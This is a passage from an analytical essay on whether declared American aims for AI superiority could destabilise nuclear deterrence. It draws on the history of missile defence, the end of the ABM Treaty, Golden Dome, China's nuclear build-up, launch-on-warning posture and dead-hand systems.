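SDI is the nearest precedent for claims that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Both involve a technology that does not yet exist and become more frightening when combined with existing weapons. But SDI came from a president who could order his government to build it, not from an essayist like Aschenbrenner. A closer parallel to SDI would be an American official announcing that AI would find Chinese missile launchers while the Pentagon deployed new weapons to destroy them.

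Andropov's fear of checkmate also applies to AI, because a rival could lose a contest for superiority without being attacked. An economic boom would sharply change an index like the KGB's. If AI raised the growth of American power to 10 percent a year while a rival's power stayed flat, the rival's score would fall from 60 to 40 in a little over four years. An analyst who treated that score as a warning of attack would be making the same mistake the KGB may have made, but might be just as alarmed.

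Signs of an AI breakthrough would also be harder to interpret than signs of a nuclear attack. The KGB's tasks included watching missile depots, where real preparations might have been visible. Someone looking for a secret AI project might notice that researchers had stopped publishing or that a data centre was using more electricity. Both also happen for commercial reasons, so a rule requiring officers to report every such sign would keep producing false alarms.

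The time pressure of 1983 applies less easily to AI. Soviet leaders feared missiles that could arrive in eight minutes, whereas a lead in AI would take months or years to turn into weapons. A government that misread an AI announcement would usually have time to gather more information before acting. It would lose that time if it also believed that AI had already exposed its missiles and an attack was imminent.

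China would have less room for error than the Soviet Union had, because its whole arsenal is less than half the size of the force the Soviets might have fired after an American surprise attack. Chinese fear might also stay hidden. The public learned of Andropov's orders only after Gordievsky defected, and a Chinese order to watch for an American AI breakthrough could remain secret for as long.

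## Why did American reassurances about missile defence fail?

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative never produced a working shield, but the United States kept developing missile defences on a smaller scale. In 2002 it left the treaty that had restricted them for thirty years. American leaders said the new interceptors would protect the country from terrorists and "rogue states", their term for hostile governments such as North Korea's. Russia's president at first agreed that his country had nothing to fear. He later changed his mind, and Chinese strategists came to see missile defence as the most serious future threat to their arsenal.

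### What the ABM Treaty limited

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per area. The Federation of American Scientists published the text and an American summary as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

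Much of the treaty was meant to stop a small defence from growing into a large one. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, so they would be little use for defending the interior. Neither side was allowed to give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to hit long-range missiles, build launchers that reloaded quickly, or develop defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. According to the summary, every Soviet activity that the Americans questioned there either stopped or had an acceptable explanation.

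Even a small missile defence can matter, because it only has to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to engage 11 warheads if it fired four at each. If an American first strike had destroyed 95 percent of Russia's 1,550 deployed warheads, about 78 would have remained, and more than 60 of those would have got through even if no interceptor missed. But if a country with 20 single-warhead missiles lost 90 percent of them, it would have two left, and the United States could fire four interceptors at each and still have 36. The 44 interceptors would therefore matter little to Russia but a great deal to a country with such a small arsenal.

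### The withdrawal and the assurances

President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. In *President Discusses National Missile Defense* (2001), he said the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks". He promised that leaving it would not undermine Russian security, and he repeated a pledge to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. When the withdrawal took effect the following June, his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002) described the task ahead as defending against "limited missile attacks".

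Bush also offered Russia cooperation on missile defence. In Moscow on 24 May 2002, he and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in which their governments agreed to exchange information about missile defence programmes, let each other's officials watch tests, and bring a shared centre for early-warning data into operation. They also agreed to study possible joint research and exercises. On the same day, the two presidents signed a treaty that made the warhead cuts binding.

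Cutting warheads is more credible than making a promise because it gives up military capability. But the United States intended to store some of the warheads it removed, so it could have put them back. The Bush administration also told the Senate that nothing in the new treaty's preamble implied any restriction on missile defences. Russia received a binding limit on offensive weapons, but only information and visits replaced the old limit on defensive ones.

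This reassurance was weaker than what Russia had in the 1990s, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still backed up such pledges. In 1995 the American and Russian presidents jointly said that any missile defences would not pose "a realistic threat to the strategic nuclear force of the other side", according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. They repeated the pledge in 1997.

### Russia's mild first reaction

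Putin called the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake, but said "with full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). He was more worried about a "legal vacuum". The White House welcomed his statement and agreed that Russia faced no threat (*Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001).

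AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001) reported that Putin also told the Financial Times he had been "prepared for certain modifications of the treaty". But Russia had refused to accept any changes when the Clinton administration asked for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). Either Putin had become more flexible or he wanted the Americans to take the blame.

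Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the General Staff, was less calm than Putin and warned of "a new spiral in the arms race". The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin* reported that Putin had defied his conservative generals by siding with the United States after September 11. He had reason to play down the American decision, because it made this policy look naive.

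The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) describes the step as more symbolic than substantive, since START II had never entered into force. The declaration did leave Russia free to keep its old multiple-warhead missiles, and adding warheads to each missile is among the simplest ways to overwhelm interceptors. But Russia had other reasons to keep them, since under START II it would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States.

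The Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told reporters that Russia had no need to retaliate because the American system existed "in virtual space, not in reality", according to Bellona (2002), an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear affairs. The Arms Control Association likewise suggested that Moscow was quiet partly because it did not expect the Americans to deploy anything soon. A Russian military weekly quoted by STAR Site (2002) was already complaining that no international law now limited American missile defences. Two years later the United States installed its first interceptor in a silo in Alaska.

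### Munich and the sites in Europe

By 2007 the United States wanted to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, officially to stop missiles from Iran. Putin (2007) rejected this explanation in *2007 Putin Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference*. He said Iran's missiles could fly only 1,600 to 1,700 kilometres, a figure Ivanov supplied from the audience.

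Putin conceded in Munich that the American defences were ineffective at present. But he said nobody knew whether they would stay that way, and if they ever worked, they would "completely" neutralise Russia's nuclear forces and leave the United States free to act as it liked. He did not claim that Bush was planning this. He said that international relations, like mathematics, had "no personal dimensions". Russia would give an "asymmetrical answer" by building weapons that could get past a defence, because these cost less than a defence of its own.

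Putin was reasoning from the worst case, as Mearsheimer expects great powers to do. Assurances about Bush's intentions could not answer Putin's argument, because it did not depend on what Bush intended.

In June 2007 Putin proposed that the Americans use data from a radar that Russia rented in Azerbaijan instead of building one in the Czech Republic. That October Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, suggested that Russians might visit the European sites, and that the United States might delay switching them on until Iran had missiles that justified it. Barack Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech plan in 2009 and replaced it with shorter-range interceptors, first on ships and later in Romania and Poland. In 2013 he dropped the most capable interceptor in the new plan. Russia repeatedly asked for a legally binding guarantee that the system would not target its missiles, but the United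 States kept refusing.

The launchers in Europe raised a separate problem. In 2019 Putin objected that the Mk-41 launchers the Americans used there could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to a transcript on Johnson's Russia List. If so, a foreign observer could not tell from the launcher alone whether it held a defensive or an offensive weapon.

### The weapons of March 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented six weapons to the Russian parliament. He described the new strategic systems as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and to the defences built since. If Russia did nothing, he said, the Americans might eventually be able to intercept all its missiles. He claimed that the United States had rejected "absolutely all" of Russia's proposals for cooperation, and did not mention Gates's offers or Obama's changes of plan.

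The six weapons fit his explanation unequally.

| Weapon | What Putin claimed for it | Connection with American missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy long-range missile | Can attack over either pole; harder to intercept as it climbs | Strong, but it also replaces an ageing Soviet missile |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile, later named Burevestnik | Flies low, with almost unlimited range | Strong |
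| Nuclear-powered underwater drone, later named Poseidon | Crosses oceans at great depth | Strong |
| Avangard, a gliding warhead | Manoeuvres at more than 20 times the speed of sound | Strong |
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Flies more than 2,000 kilometres at 10 times the speed of sound | Weak for defences on American soil, though it could strike bases in Europe |
| A laser | Already with the troops | None given |

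Cooper pointed out in *Russia's Invincible Weapons* that Putin never said what the laser was for. Some of the other weapons were far from ready. Putin said only that Russia could now begin developing weapons based on the nuclear-powered missile and the underwater drone.

### China's objections

RFE/RL (2001) reported that China had sharply opposed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty before 2001, and that Bush telephoned its leader, Jiang Zemin, on the day he announced it. Chinese leaders had more cause for concern than Russian ones, because a defence large enough to stop a few North Korean missiles might also stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike.

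American policy also gave Chinese planners reason to doubt the reassurances. Even under Obama, the United States avoided saying that it and China were each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, according to Brookings (2019). It sought weapons for damage limitation instead. Chinese planners who heard that the interceptors were meant for rogue states could also read that Washington wanted to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation.

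In a policy brief based on their article *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel report that Chinese strategists saw missile defence as the most serious future threat to China's arsenal. The existing American system was small, but the strategists worried about what it could become.

They nevertheless expected China to keep its basic strategy of retaliating after an attack, while modestly enlarging its arsenal, improving its weapons and allowing a little doubt about its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That matches Wu Riqiang's finding that in 2010 China still kept a small force without an assured ability to retaliate. For at least the first decade after the ABM Treaty ended, missile defence seems to have influenced the kind of force China built more than its size.

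### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Bush had said that leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would not threaten Russia, but Trump's order covered Russia and China as well as North Korea. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) points out that the order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before they are launched. A country with both capabilities could destroy many of a rival's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest.

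China and Russia criticised the Golden Dome plan in a joint statement on strategic stability in early May 2025. Later that month Trump announced a $175 billion version. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said it had "clear offensive implications" and urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it a "sovereign matter" and said there were no details to assess yet, according to TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation*. His answer resembled Ivanov's in 2002, when Russia also saw little point in reacting to a system that did not exist. Peskov was probably being diplomatic, since his government had just signed a statement against the plan.

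Xi and Putin returned to the subject in Beijing on 20 May 2026, in a joint statement that called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability", according to Reuters' *US ‘Golden Dome’ plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026). They complained that the system would destroy the missiles of "peer adversaries", including "before they are launched". Both complaints match the wording of Trump's order. This is unusually good evidence that rival governments read an American declaration and treated it as a threat to their deterrents. The declaration was a presidential order with a budget behind it, and it concerned missiles, not AI.

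The Pentagon has since described a more modest programme. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage would defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" and would be complete by 2028. A second stage would add new technologies, such as directed energy, by 2035. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) contrasts Guetlein's estimate of $185 billion over ten years with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion over twenty years for everything in Trump's order. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even that larger system, and that some of their missiles would hit their targets.

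The most contentious part of Golden Dome is a plan to put interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have banned. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition. The Senate majority leader has said that Congress is unlikely to approve some of the money Trump requested for 2027.

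China may already be preparing to attack satellites of this kind. According to *Кінетична зброя в космосі та «Золотий купол» за $1,2 трлн* (2026), the Pentagon confirmed in late 2026 that China had tested a weapon in space, which Reuters had reported could hit another satellite with a missile or projectile. But China could have wanted such a weapon anyway, because American forces depend on satellites for communications and surveillance.

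### Why the assurances did not last

A president can speak only for his own government, but nuclear weapons stay in service for decades. Bush's assurance in December 2001 was probably sincere, but a little over 23 years later Trump ordered the kind of defence that Bush had said he was not building. A Russian planner who had relied on Bush's assurance would have been wrong about American policy.

The Russian planner needed a promise that would hold even if relations got worse. Americans can argue that the United States had reason to change its aims because Russia and China had expanded and modernised their forces in the meantime. Even if they are right, that would not have reassured him.

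Interceptors are also easy to add once a country has the radars, the command network and a design that works. The 44 interceptors in Alaska and California were fewer than half of what the ABM Treaty allowed at a single site, so their number alone cannot explain the alarm. The treaty would have given Russia years of warning before the United States could defend its whole territory. Without it, the existing system could be the start of a much larger one. Lamb and Grego, who consider Golden Dome both ineffective and dangerous, similarly argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become, and that a huge budget and an ambitious goal lead them to expect the worst.

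Information and visits could not reassure Russia about future American missile defences. A Russian officer who watched a missile test would have learned what the interceptor could do that day, but not how many the Americans would build in ten years. Only a binding limit could have addressed that concern, and the United States refused to accept one. The refusal was weaker evidence of American intentions than Russia may have thought. A government planning to disarm Russia would have refused, but so would a government that feared North Korea and wanted to be free to build more interceptors as the North Korean arsenal grew.

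A treaty would not have been a permanent guarantee either, since Bush left the ABM Treaty with six months' notice. But the ABM Treaty had lasted thirty years, and Russia knew at once when it ended. Putin seems to have given more weight to official documents than to private assurances. In his 2018 speech he complained about the latest American nuclear policy review and said that anyone could offer soothing words behind closed doors, "but we read what is written".

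### Was missile defence an excuse?

The interceptors did not work very well. One hit its target in a test in early December 2001, the programme's third success, according to PBS (2001). But *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2001) reported that the new booster rocket failed again on the day Bush announced the withdrawal. In later tests the interceptors hit only a little more than half their targets. Russia could hardly have believed that such a system would stop hundreds of warheads.

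Poor interceptor test results are less reassuring to a country with few missiles, because the defender can fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor independently has a 50 percent chance of a hit, four of them have a 15 in 16 chance of stopping a warhead. A decoy that fooled one might fool all four, but a Chinese planner who wanted to be sure of retaliating could not rely on that.

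Some of Russia's weapons also had older origins. Putin denied in 2018 that they were leftovers from the Soviet Union, though he admitted borrowing some ideas from Soviet designers. Analysts generally trace Avangard to a Soviet project of the 1980s. Bush's withdrawal was therefore not the original cause, but missile defence was not necessarily a pretext, because the Soviet project was itself a reply to Reagan's missile shield. After the speech, an American spokeswoman said that Russia had been developing destabilising weapons for more than a decade, according to DW's *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up*. That timeline is consistent with Putin's account, because he had announced a successful test of a manoeuvring weapon in 2004, two years after the treaty ended.

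Putin had political reasons to exaggerate the threat. He gave the speech 17 days before a presidential election. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear ‘Super Weapons’ Aimed at US* (2018) argues that he campaigned on Russia's nuclear power because the economy offered little to boast about. An analyst quoted by DW thought Putin wanted the West to recognise Russia as an equal. China could also gain from complaining, since objections to American defences draw attention away from its own growing arsenal.

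The design of the Russian weapons is better evidence of Russia's motives than the speeches. Ordinary missiles could already reach any American city. A nuclear-powered cruise missile or a torpedo that crosses an ocean is a costly and awkward substitute, and its main military advantage is avoiding interceptors in space. Russia would have had less reason to pay for such weapons if it had cared only about replacing old missiles. Prestige may explain some of the spending, but Russia was probably also worried about missile defence, mostly because of what it might become.

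### How far does this apply to AI?

American promises about AI would face the same difficulties. An official could say that the United States will not use AI against China's nuclear forces, but a later president could change the policy. AI companies would make reassurance harder, because they develop the most capable models and could release a better one without any change in government policy.

Russia could count the missile-defence silos in Alaska, photograph the radars and follow the tests, but its leaders still did not believe American assurances. The capabilities of an AI model are much harder to check, and a government can copy the model to thousands of computers in much less time than it takes to build one interceptor. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the ABM Treaty, they foresaw that new technology might fall outside its definitions, so they agreed to discuss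 limits on any defence "based on other physical principles" if one appeared. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI that could help to find or destroy nuclear weapons.

Russia also knew what it had to defeat. Interceptors in Alaska are designed to hit warheads on predictable paths through space, so Russian engineers could work on weapons that flew lower, manoeuvred or travelled underwater. A state that fears AI would not know whether to protect its submarines, its launch orders or its mobile launchers first. It might try to protect all of them, or build more weapons of every kind.

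In other respects the comparison overstates the danger. A long-range missile interceptor has one main purpose, while most AI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The United States has also announced no programme to defeat China's deterrent with AI. Russia presented its new weapons about 16 years after calling the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty harmless, and it reacted most strongly after the United States had built missile defences.

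Golden Dome could combine the two problems, because AI may help its interceptors tell real warheads from decoys. China could count the interceptors in orbit, but it could not see from the ground whether a software update had made them more accurate.

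## Have the declared aims led to larger arsenals or launch on warning?

China has the fastest-growing nuclear arsenal, so it offers the best test of whether American talk of AI supremacy makes rivals build more weapons. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that China has about 620 warheads. They note that the other four nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also adding warheads, though more slowly. Two of them, Britain and France, have little reason to fear American AI.

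### What China had begun before 2024

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. They contain 320 silos: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The Pentagon counted a little over 200 Chinese warheads in 2020, more than 400 in 2022 and more than 500 in 2023. Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024, so neither his essays nor the later American statements could have started the build-up.

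Growth has slowed since then. The Pentagon put China's warhead total in the low 600s through 2024 and reported slower production than in earlier years. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites a SIPRI estimate that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, compared with roughly 100 a year between 2020 and 2024. Chinese production should have risen if American declarations were driving it. But the Pentagon did not explain the slowdown, and outsiders cannot count Chinese warheads precisely enough to be sure of a change this recent.

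The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620, China would have to add between 76 and 95 a year, at least about four times as many as it added in 2025. The Pentagon had already forecast in November 2021 that China could have as many as 1,000 by 2030, so it did not arrive at this number by allowing for Chinese fears of AGI. Kristensen and colleagues think it extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. American forecasts have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice as many as the Pentagon later counted.

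China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. A much larger arsenal would need new material. Two reactors under construction in Fujian province could supply it, although China insists they are civilian. Russia had delivered the first reactor's initial fuel by December 2022, so this option also predates the American statements.

Timing cannot fully show whether the declared aims have led to larger arsenals, because nuclear weapons take years to build. If Xi Jinping read Hegseth's January 2026 order and decided to double the number of silos, satellite images might not show the result for some time.

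### Why China wanted more weapons

Many experts think China is trying to ensure that enough of its missiles would survive an American attack. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for the Center for Global Security Research at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes several versions of this explanation. Fiona Cunningham, for example, argues that China still aims to prevent nuclear coercion and be able to retaliate, as it always has, and has only changed the means.

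The silos fit this explanation. They lie deeper inside China than almost all its other bases for long-range missiles, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons against them. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys. But if each warhead had about a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, the 2017 rate, only about three silos would survive on average. The silos would therefore use up an enemy's warheads, but China could not rely on the missiles inside surviving unless it launched them before the warheads arrived.

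Zhao doubts that American weapons were the main cause of China's nuclear buildup. The United States has improved its forces gradually, and China did not expand its arsenal much after Reagan announced his missile shield or after Bush left the ABM Treaty. If missile defence were the chief worry, China could have bought better decoys or more manoeuvrable missiles, as Russia did, instead of digging hundreds of silos. Senior Chinese experts, including some in the military, still called the deterrent largely credible shortly before the silos became public, and many say privately that they do not understand the military reason for the silos.

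Zhao also points out that Chinese state media passed the silos off as windmills. He argues that if American weapons had been the reason for the silos, the government would have said so and put pressure on Washington. This is weaker evidence than the experts' surprise, because a government that hides the size of its arsenal might deny building silos whatever its motive. Zhao was writing before Trump ordered Golden Dome, which gave China a new reason to worry about missile defence.

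Zhao's own explanation is political. Chinese leaders since Mao Zedong have believed that nuclear weapons make other countries take China seriously. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without them China could not have been called a major power with significant influence, and in 2016 Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. In Zhao's account, Xi expected more tension with the United States and decided to enlarge the force. As relations worsened, he came to see an existential threat and sped up the programme. He hoped a stronger arsenal would persuade Americans to accept China's political system and live with it peacefully.

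Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s, the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed its leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is. China built its 1980s force to counter the Soviet Union, and its main adversary is now the United States.

If Zhao and Zhang are right, American declarations could matter even if AI never finds a Chinese missile, because they would add to the impression that the United States is an enemy bent on dominating China. But export controls, tariffs and arms sales to Taiwan would add to that impression too, and nobody has shown that Xi gave the declarations any particular weight.

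Taiwan is a further reason for the build-up. If China tried to take the island, it would want to deter the United States from intervening, or from using a small nuclear weapon against an invasion fleet. According to Cheng, the researchers David Logan and Phillip Saunders think China wants to deter such limited nuclear use as well as to secure its ability to retaliate. The Pentagon believes China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, which would be less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Such weapons could be useful in a regional war, but would be of little use for retaliating against an attempt to disarm China.

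The Chinese military may also be building more because it is now allowed to. Earlier leaders restrained its nuclear plans, and Zhao reports that Xi lifted those limits and told it to move fast. His backing also protects the programme from outside scrutiny. According to a comparison cited by Cheng, the 2020 edition of a leading military textbook dropped the 2017 edition's references to limits on nuclear forces. With money, factories and Xi's approval, the military could keep expanding its arsenal even after the original reason for doing so has faded.

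### What fear of AI could still explain

Chinese military researchers have published concerns about AI's effect on their country's missiles since at least 2021, so fear of American AI may have influenced China's nuclear build-up without starting it. Any influence would most likely show in the pace of the build-up, the mix of weapons and China's attitude to arms control.

The pace of China's buildup so far shows no sign of a response to the declared aims. The mix of weapons is harder to interpret. AI mainly threatens weapons that depend on hiding, such as submarines and mobile launchers. An enemy already knows where the silos are, so a planner who expected American AI to find everything else might come to prefer silos and launch on warning. Yet China is still spending heavily on weapons that can be hidden. It is building more missile submarines and designing a new class, and in July 2026 it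 fired a submarine missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Buying several kinds of weapon could be a hedge against uncertainty about which ones an enemy might learn to find, but China might simply want the full range of forces that the United States and Russia have.

Fear of AI could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) attributes this suggestion to Buckley's *New York Times* review of Chinese studies. It makes sense, because a country that agreed to stay at 620 warheads could not add more if American sensors improved. But China has never accepted such a limit. The American and Russian stockpiles, each about six or seven times larger than its own, have been a sufficient reason to refuse for decades.

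After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that China could catch up with the United States within a decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). To match the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads in that time, China would have to add roughly 300 a year, three times its yearly rate between 2020 and 2024.

### How an early-warning counterstrike would work

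An early-warning counterstrike, China's version of launch on warning, is meant to save the missiles in those 320 silos from a first strike. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, sets out the Pentagon's description of the warning system. Adding the decision and the launch gives this sequence:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of an enemy missile within about 90 seconds of its launch.
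2. An alert reaches a Chinese command centre within three to four minutes.
3. Large radars on the ground pick up the missile as it approaches and check the satellite's report.
4. China's leaders decide whether the attack is real and whether to retaliate.
5. Crews receive the order and fire, and their missiles leave the silos before the enemy warheads explode.

A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China, but Chinese radars cannot detect it at first, and sending the launch order and firing also take time. Kristensen has estimated that Chinese leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

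China traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have delayed retaliation for hours or possibly days, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. A government that is confident it can retaliate later does not need to decide within minutes whether to launch, as launch on warning requires.

### Is China adopting it?

Cheng concludes that China is "likely adopting" a launch-on-warning posture. Chinese strategists had described it long before anyone in Washington talked about winning AGI. In a 2013 textbook, the Academy of Military Science said China could fire once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. During an exercise in November 2021, commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the battalion's commander ordered his troops to launch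 on the spot. The report of the exercise did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear.

China has since been acquiring the equipment to launch on warning. The Pentagon thinks it probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In December 2024 China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that it could launch many silo-based missiles quickly, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. The Pentagon also believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos and that these are "very likely intended to support" an early-warning counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

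Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They have found no widespread loading of the silos in commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have secret sources. They also note that China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, and that Xi has removed so many Rocket Force commanders for corruption that he is unlikely to hand warheads to the force in normal times. Some silos had lids that did not open properly. China could equally be using the satellites and exercises to prepare to load its missiles and launch quickly in a crisis, without committing itself to launch on warning.

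Logan and Saunders (2025) find in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* that China has working warning systems, missiles it can fire at short notice and the means to send orders quickly, but does not appear to have changed its posture yet. Their judgement fits the evidence best. China has probably acquired the option of launching on warning, but it is not known whether Xi intends to use it.

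The Chinese government has not admitted to adopting the posture. Fu Cong, formerly the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, has said that launching on warning would break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 textbook argues that it would not, since the enemy would already have fired.

None of the writings or exercises described here gives American AI ambitions as the reason. The Soviet Union and the United States built similar systems during the Cold War, and both Russia and the United States still defend them as necessary.

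### What an alarm means

Because no warning system is perfect, leaders should interpret an alarm in light of how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. Suppose a set of sensors catches 99 percent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

If leaders think the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, they would expect one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms in a million days. An alarm would therefore have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If they think the daily chance is one in 1,000, they would expect 1,000 attacks in a million days. With equally good sensors, they would detect 990 of those attacks and get about 999 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 50 percent chance of being real.

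American procedures guard against false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars, to agree. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. The protection is much weaker if the sensors share a fault. The last column of the table shows the result if a single flaw, such as a software error, sets off both sensors on one day in 10,000.

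| Leaders' estimate of the daily chance of attack | One sensor gives an alarm | Two independent sensors agree | Two sensors agree but share a possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% chance it is real | 50% | 1% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |

Analysts disagree about whether China has this protection. Korda thinks China is developing a system much like the American and Russian ones. The Jamestown Foundation article *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) agrees that China has both satellites and radars but says it probably does not require each to detect an attack independently. Chinese researchers are trying to merge data from many sensors, often with machine learning, to produce a single assessment faster. Officers who receive only that assessment may not be able to tell whether the satellite and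 the radar each detected a missile. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be very confident about such a secret system.

Chinese engineers also seem more afraid of missing an attack than of a false alarm. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The writers mostly wanted to avoid missed detections, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. In November 2025 a Chinese military university praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that had slowed command. Others are more cautious, including an expert who argued against automated retaliation in the *PLA Daily* in 2021, citing false alarms from 1980 and 1983.

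An American mistake in the spring of 2026 suggests how an AI error could mislead commanders. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The headline is exaggerated, since stopping a ship is far from nuclear war, and no missile-warning system was involved. But officers acted on the false report even though they had far longer to check it than a missile alarm would allow.

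Declared aims would do little to make an alarm more credible in peacetime. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a declaration raised a rival's estimate that the United States was aggressive from 20 to 27 percent, a factor of about 1.4. If the estimated daily chance of attack rose by the same factor from one in a million, the chance that an alarm from a single sensor was real would rise from 0.10 to 0.13 percent. A war over Taiwan could raise the estimated daily chance of attack a thousandfold, to one in 1,000, which no speech is likely to do. The same declaration would then raise the chance that the alarm was real from about 50 to 57 percent.

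Fear of American AI could make a leader feel forced to fire on an alarm he would once have ignored, even if he thinks an attack is no more likely than before. A leader who is sure that enough of his missiles would survive can wait for the first explosion, even if the alarm has a 50 percent chance of being real. But if he thinks the Americans have used AI to locate all his launchers and submarines, he may fear losing his whole deterrent by waiting.

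### Delegated launch and the dead hand

Goldstein and Salib predict that states threatened by AGI would also make retaliation less dependent on a single leader. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows. If AI-guided drones assassinated him, the country might be unable to retaliate until officials worked out who had succeeded him. Letting more people order a launch would avoid this delay, as would an automatic "dead hand" that needs no order. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak state might get around missile defences by threatening to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, counting on the resulting damage to the world's climate to deter an attacker.

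The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, is the precedent usually cited. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would have switched it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviet Union reportedly considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

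Perimeter was risky because it gave junior officers the power to start a nuclear exchange if the sensors and communications failed together. But it also reduced the need to launch on warning, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to see whether an alarm was false. A state that feared an AI-assisted strike on its leaders might be safer with a system like Perimeter than with orders to fire at the first alarm, as long as people still made the final decision.

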